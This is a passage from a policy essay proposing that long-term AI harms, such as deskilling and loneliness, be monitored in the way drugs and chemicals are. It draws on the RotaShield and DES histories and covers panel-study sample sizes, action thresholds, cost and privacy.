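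European monitoring therefore continues for as long as a drug is on sale. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a company normally reports every six months for the first two years, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national authorities review the reports and, according to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, assess all drugs with the same active substance together, even when different companies sell them. If the reviewers find a new risk or a change in the balance of benefits and risks, they can call for more research or new warnings. They don't need a fixed number of cases to act.

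Monitoring worked for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American regulators licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but officials recommended watching for the condition. They also gave it its own search term in the national reporting system, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

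By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of intussusception. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows that this evidence was weak. Chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, and only 12 of the reported cases occurred in that week. But doctors don't report every case, and small studies in California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. The CDC recommended postponing vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, RotaShield, in October. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the extra risk at about one case per 10,000 recipients.

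The warning about diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, came much too late. According to *Are the Effects of DES Over?*, American doctors prescribed it from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages, even though a 1953 study had found that it didn't. Researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it until 1971, when between 2 and 4 million pregnant women had already received the drug. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that doctors diagnosed most of these cancers between the ages of 14 and 22. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) studied the daughters' generation up to the age of 69 and found signs that the higher risk persists.

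The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield harmed some of the infants who received it, usually within days, and officials already knew what to look for. DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women, harmed some of their daughters about twenty years later. Many slow AI harms would be more like those of DES. For example, if hospitals stop training radiologists to work without AI, the patients harmed may be people who are children today.

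### Long-term tests of chemicals

Chemical regulators rely more on tests done in advance. The standard cancer test is *Test No. 451* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Laboratories dose rats or mice every day, normally for 24 months, which is most of the animals' lives. They need at least 400 animals, with 50 of each sex at each of three doses and in an undosed control group. Long dosing can reveal cumulative toxicity, which the US *Code of Federal Regulations* defines as harm that repeated doses cause because a substance keeps acting or builds up in the body.

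In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency must restrict an industrial chemical if it finds an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, but tumours in rats don't automatically lead to a ban. AI researchers have no equivalent of the rat, whose adult life can be observed in two years.

AI evaluators could learn from how chemists measure what has built up in people. *Temporal trends of brominated flame retardants in milk from Stockholm mothers, 1980-2004* (Fängström, Strid and Bergman, 2005) found that three flame retardants in breast milk had peaked in the mid-1990s. Other Swedish samples showed that levels had been rising since the early 1970s. The EU banned the main product containing these chemicals in 2004, after the decline had begun, so the ban can't explain the turning point. Monitoring still revealed a build-up that no mother could have noticed, and then showed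 it reversing.

Governments responded late to some other chemicals. Levels of several PFAS, which are used in waterproof and non-stick coatings, rose in Stockholm mothers' milk from 1972 to 2016. Governments did not agree to eliminate one of them, PFHxS, worldwide until 2022.

Breast milk is a useful record because it contains chemicals a mother has absorbed from every sofa and television around her, whoever made them. Researchers can also test an old sample for a chemical that nobody was worried about at the time it was collected. A hospital could keep a similar archive by having its radiologists read the same few hundred scans without AI every year and storing their readings.

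### Changing models and missing control groups

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against taking the comparison with drugs too far. A drug usually has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system changes over time and works differently in different settings. But the paper notes that researchers can measure the effects of both drugs and AI without fully understanding how they work.

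Because models change often, the best approach is to follow people instead of models. Researchers would record which models each person used and when, then estimate the effect of ten years of AI use. They couldn't isolate the effect of a single model, but if a trend changed soon after a particular release, they would know which model to investigate.

It is hard to find people who don't use AI to compare with those who do, but staggered access can help when an institution introduces a new product. For example, a health service that plans to give 60 hospitals software for reading scans could draw lots so that 20 start in 2027, 20 in 2029 and 20 in 2031. For the first four years, some hospitals would still be working without the software. Drawing lots by hospital would also let researchers measure effects on training and teamwork.

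After 2031, researchers can only compare longer use with shorter use. If unaided skill falls by one percentage point a year, the first group stays 4 points behind the last. If the decline stops after five years of use, the last group falls to the same level as the first in 2036, and everyone is 5 points worse than before. Researchers would detect that loss only if they had kept the scores from 2027. Developers can no longer stagger access to general chatbots that anyone can already use, but they could still stagger new features.

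### Types of use and access to data

Many people use several AI products, so a survey should ask what they do with AI as well as which company's product they use. DES shows what happens when researchers can't measure exposure properly. White and colleagues knew only when women were born, so they had to treat everyone born from 1947 to 1971 as potentially exposed. If 3% of those women had been exposed and DES had multiplied their risk by 40, the average risk for the whole generation would have risen by a factor of only

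0.97 + 0.03 × 40 = 2.17.

A survey that asked only "Do you use AI?" would have the same problem. Suppose 5% of users treat AI as a companion and become lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, while the rest are unaffected. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. If they studied companion use separately, about 390 per group would be enough. (They would still have to allow for the fact that lonely people may be more likely to seek a companion.)

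How people use AI within a single activity matters too. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, in which those with an AI tutor that could give direct answers did better during practice. After losing access, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who hadn't used AI. A useful survey would therefore ask students whether AI solves problems for them or helps them work out the solutions themselves.

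People remember their own habits badly, and the companies hold the records of them. Ziosi and colleagues divide monitoring information into data on how models are integrated and used, usage data from particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. Different organisations often hold these types of data. A developer might know how often a hospital's software calls its model, while only the hospital knows what happened to the patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies this separation as an obstacle to monitoring across organisations.

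Independent researchers could ask volunteers for permission to combine their records from every AI product they use. Li and colleagues also want researchers to have properly governed access to evidence about repeated use. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but legislators designed it mainly for those services, not for private conversations with AI assistants. Researchers would also need to be financially independent of developers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug monitoring to AI, argues that evaluators who depend on a developer's money end up with the developer's conflicts of interest.

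### A ten-year panel

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly. Suppose researchers use one to test whether an assistant that remembers earlier conversations makes people lonelier. They would randomly assign volunteers to have the memory feature on or off, and developers would keep each person's setting whenever the model changed. The comparison could then run for ten years even if every model were replaced within a year.

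To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

16/0.05² = 6,400 people in each group.

(The 16 is a common rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². Using the unrounded value gives about 6,300.) An effect of this size would move an average person past only 2 people in 100. But if "severely lonely" means at least two standard deviations above the original average, the same shift would add about 280,000 severely lonely people in a population of 100 million.

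The study needs 6,400 people per group at the end, so it has to start with many more. If 10% of those remaining drop out each year, about 35% (0.9^10) will be left after ten years.

| Dropout each year | Left after ten years | Needed at the start, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10,700 |
| 10% | 35% | 18,400 |
| 20% | 11% | 59,600 |

If 10% of participants drop out each year, a ten-year study needs to enrol about 36,700 people across the two groups. Keeping dropout that low would be hard. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of its participants in about a year, and at that rate a ten-year study would need about 133 million people per group.

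Enrolling more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who drop out differ from those who stay. If an AI's memory of its users made some of them so dependent on AI that they stopped answering surveys, the remaining users would look healthier than the full group. Researchers should therefore spend money on finding people who drop out, even if that means starting with a smaller panel.

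The sample size also depends on the design. If loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.5 with loneliness after ten years, adjusting for the starting level reduces the number of people needed by a quarter. Assigning whole workplaces instead of individuals increases it, because colleagues resemble one another. With 50 people in each workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues, the study needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many people.

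Researchers could base the timetable on follow-up for gene therapy, which can permanently change a patient's cells. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Long Term Follow-up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), recommends taking a full medical history before treatment. It also recommends that, for at least the first five years where the product requires it, doctors record other drugs and exposures that could cause the same harm. After that, they contact each patient at least once a year. Researchers running an AI panel would similarly test people's skills and ask about their friendships before assigning them to a group, then record every other AI product they used.

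Rare harms need a different method from the panel. If one user in 10,000 stopped taking a necessary medicine each year, the whole panel would contain only about 23 cases in ten years. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a system like the one for drugs, in which a regulator collects reports of suspected harm and searches the many minor reports for the few severe ones. Such a system could cover every user, though it would miss harms that people don't recognise or don't connect with AI.

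### Thresholds that oblige someone to act

Finding a harm early doesn't guarantee prompt action. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that, for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of the harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal. When a harm was reported sooner after launch, action did not follow the report any faster. Regulators withdrew 39% of the products in only one country.

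A threshold set in advance could shorten the delay. Suppose a hospital regulator tests radiologists without AI every year, and in 2027 the radiologists find 90% of tumours. Before seeing later results, the regulator adopts a rule that applies if the detection rate is more than 3 percentage points below the 2027 level two years in a row. The regulator must then publish a response within 90 days, and hospitals must give radiologists a minimum amount of practice without AI.

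If the rate falls by one point a year, its gap from the fixed baseline grows each year. The rate reaches 86% in 2031 and 85% in 2032, so the rule takes effect in year 5. In the earlier example, a hospital system noticed the loss in year 12, too late to complete the ten years of training new specialists need before its last teachers retired in year 20. If it had started in year 5, the training would have ended in year 15, five years before those teachers retired.

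The same dates help to set the threshold. Training has to begin by year 10, so the regulator should choose a fall it expects to detect well before then. Different groups may need different thresholds. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of longer chatbot sessions, which could be healthy engagement in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents.

The paper proposes sending serious findings to the organisations that use the system, the regulator for that sector and national cybersecurity bodies. Each might wait for the others to act, so the rule should name one body that has to reply. That body could decide to do nothing, but it would have to say so publicly and give reasons.

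Some duties also have to continue after a company withdraws a model, which is when monitoring under the EU's Code of Practice ends. Drug law is weak here too, since a company that no longer has permission to sell a drug is only "encouraged" to keep collecting reports of side effects, according to EMA. The FDA recommends up to fifteen years of follow-up for gene-editing products, and FDA Law Blog's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (2025) explains that some cell and gene therapies may need monitoring for the rest of a patient's life. An AI developer could deposit a copy of each model and its safety records with an independent archive, and pay for the follow-up while the model still earns money. Researchers could then continue the follow-up even if the company closed.

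### Cost, false alarms, privacy and shared responsibility

A panel of 36,700 people would need about 252,000 interviews over ten years, including the first and last. At $200 each, the interviews would cost about $50 million, or $5 million a year. Li and colleagues acknowledge that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, but they say companies can test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops. A panel need not delay anything, since it studies products people already use. Regulators can also save the longest studies for the products that most need them. For example, the FDA recommends no long-term follow-up for some gene therapies, up to five years for others, and fifteen years for those most likely to cause delayed harm.

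With many indicators, some will cross their thresholds by chance. If a regulator tracks 20 and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every year, it should expect ten false alarms in a decade. Requiring two bad years in a row would reduce this to about 0.45 if the errors were independent, at the price of a year's delay. (They wouldn't be fully independent, because a mistake in the baseline year affects every later comparison.)

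The first response to an alarm can also be mild. The CDC postponed RotaShield partly because it expected more data within months and the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. A mistaken postponement would therefore have done little harm. Permanent withdrawal is a bigger step, and the harm it could do varies by country. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide, so a poorer country might reasonably have kept the vaccine. An AI regulator could likewise begin by requiring more practice or a warning, and restrict a product only if the evidence became stronger.

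Privacy is the hardest of these problems, because conversations with AI can reveal more than a medical file. Li and colleagues warn that searching for slow harms does not justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent, limited storage and minimal data collection. The panel's researchers could record that someone spent three hours seeking personal advice without keeping the conversation. But privacy rules can also interrupt long studies. White and colleagues report that fewer doctors sent cases to a registry of DES-related cancers after an American health-privacy law took effect in 2003, when many of the daughters were reaching middle age. Researchers should therefore ask at the start for consent to the full ten years, and let people leave whenever they like.

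Companies may also object that nobody can prove whose product caused the harm. If someone uses five assistants equally, researchers may never be able to tell which one made them lonely. Drug regulators partly avoid this problem by assessing all products with the same active substance together. An AI regulator could likewise assess a whole category, such as companion chatbots, and require the same change from every company. It could divide the cost by share of use, so a company with a 40% share would pay $2 million of the $5 million a year. This would work less well for models that people download and run themselves, because their developers may have neither usage records nor income from them.

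### Monitoring programmes in 2025 and 2026

Several existing programmes already do part of this work:

| Programme | What it records | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | How people use Claude for work | Other companies' products, and what later happens to the same people |
| US Census Bureau's business survey | Whether firms use AI | Effects on workers' skills and on customers |
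| Bank of Korea's employment study | Jobs by age and by exposure to AI | A way to separate AI from other causes |
| OECD's incident monitor | Harms and hazards reported in the media | Harms that involve no newsworthy incident |
| UK AI Security Institute's studies of users | Effects of AI on people in controlled trials | Follow-up lasting years |

The Korean study comes closest to detecting a slow change in a whole society. The World Internet Conference reports that in the industries where youth employment fell, employment among people in their fifties rose. This is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer juniors, though AI may not be the cause.

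The OECD's monitor shows the limits of counting incidents. Its annual count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and the count for 2026 passed the 2025 total within eight months. More news coverage of AI would raise the count even if harm stayed the same, and a gradual loss of human skills would hardly affect it.

None of the five programmes has a published threshold at which a named body must act. Monitoring is limited even in medicine, where regulators have the most experience. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

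The cheapest improvement may be to add questions about AI to household panels that governments and universities already run. Understanding Society, for instance, has interviewed members of the same British households every year since 2009, so it has records of their well-being and work from before ChatGPT existed, which a new panel could not collect. If existing panels asked their members every year what they used AI for, researchers could see whose lives changed, when, and after what kind of use, although they could not assign people to use AI at random.
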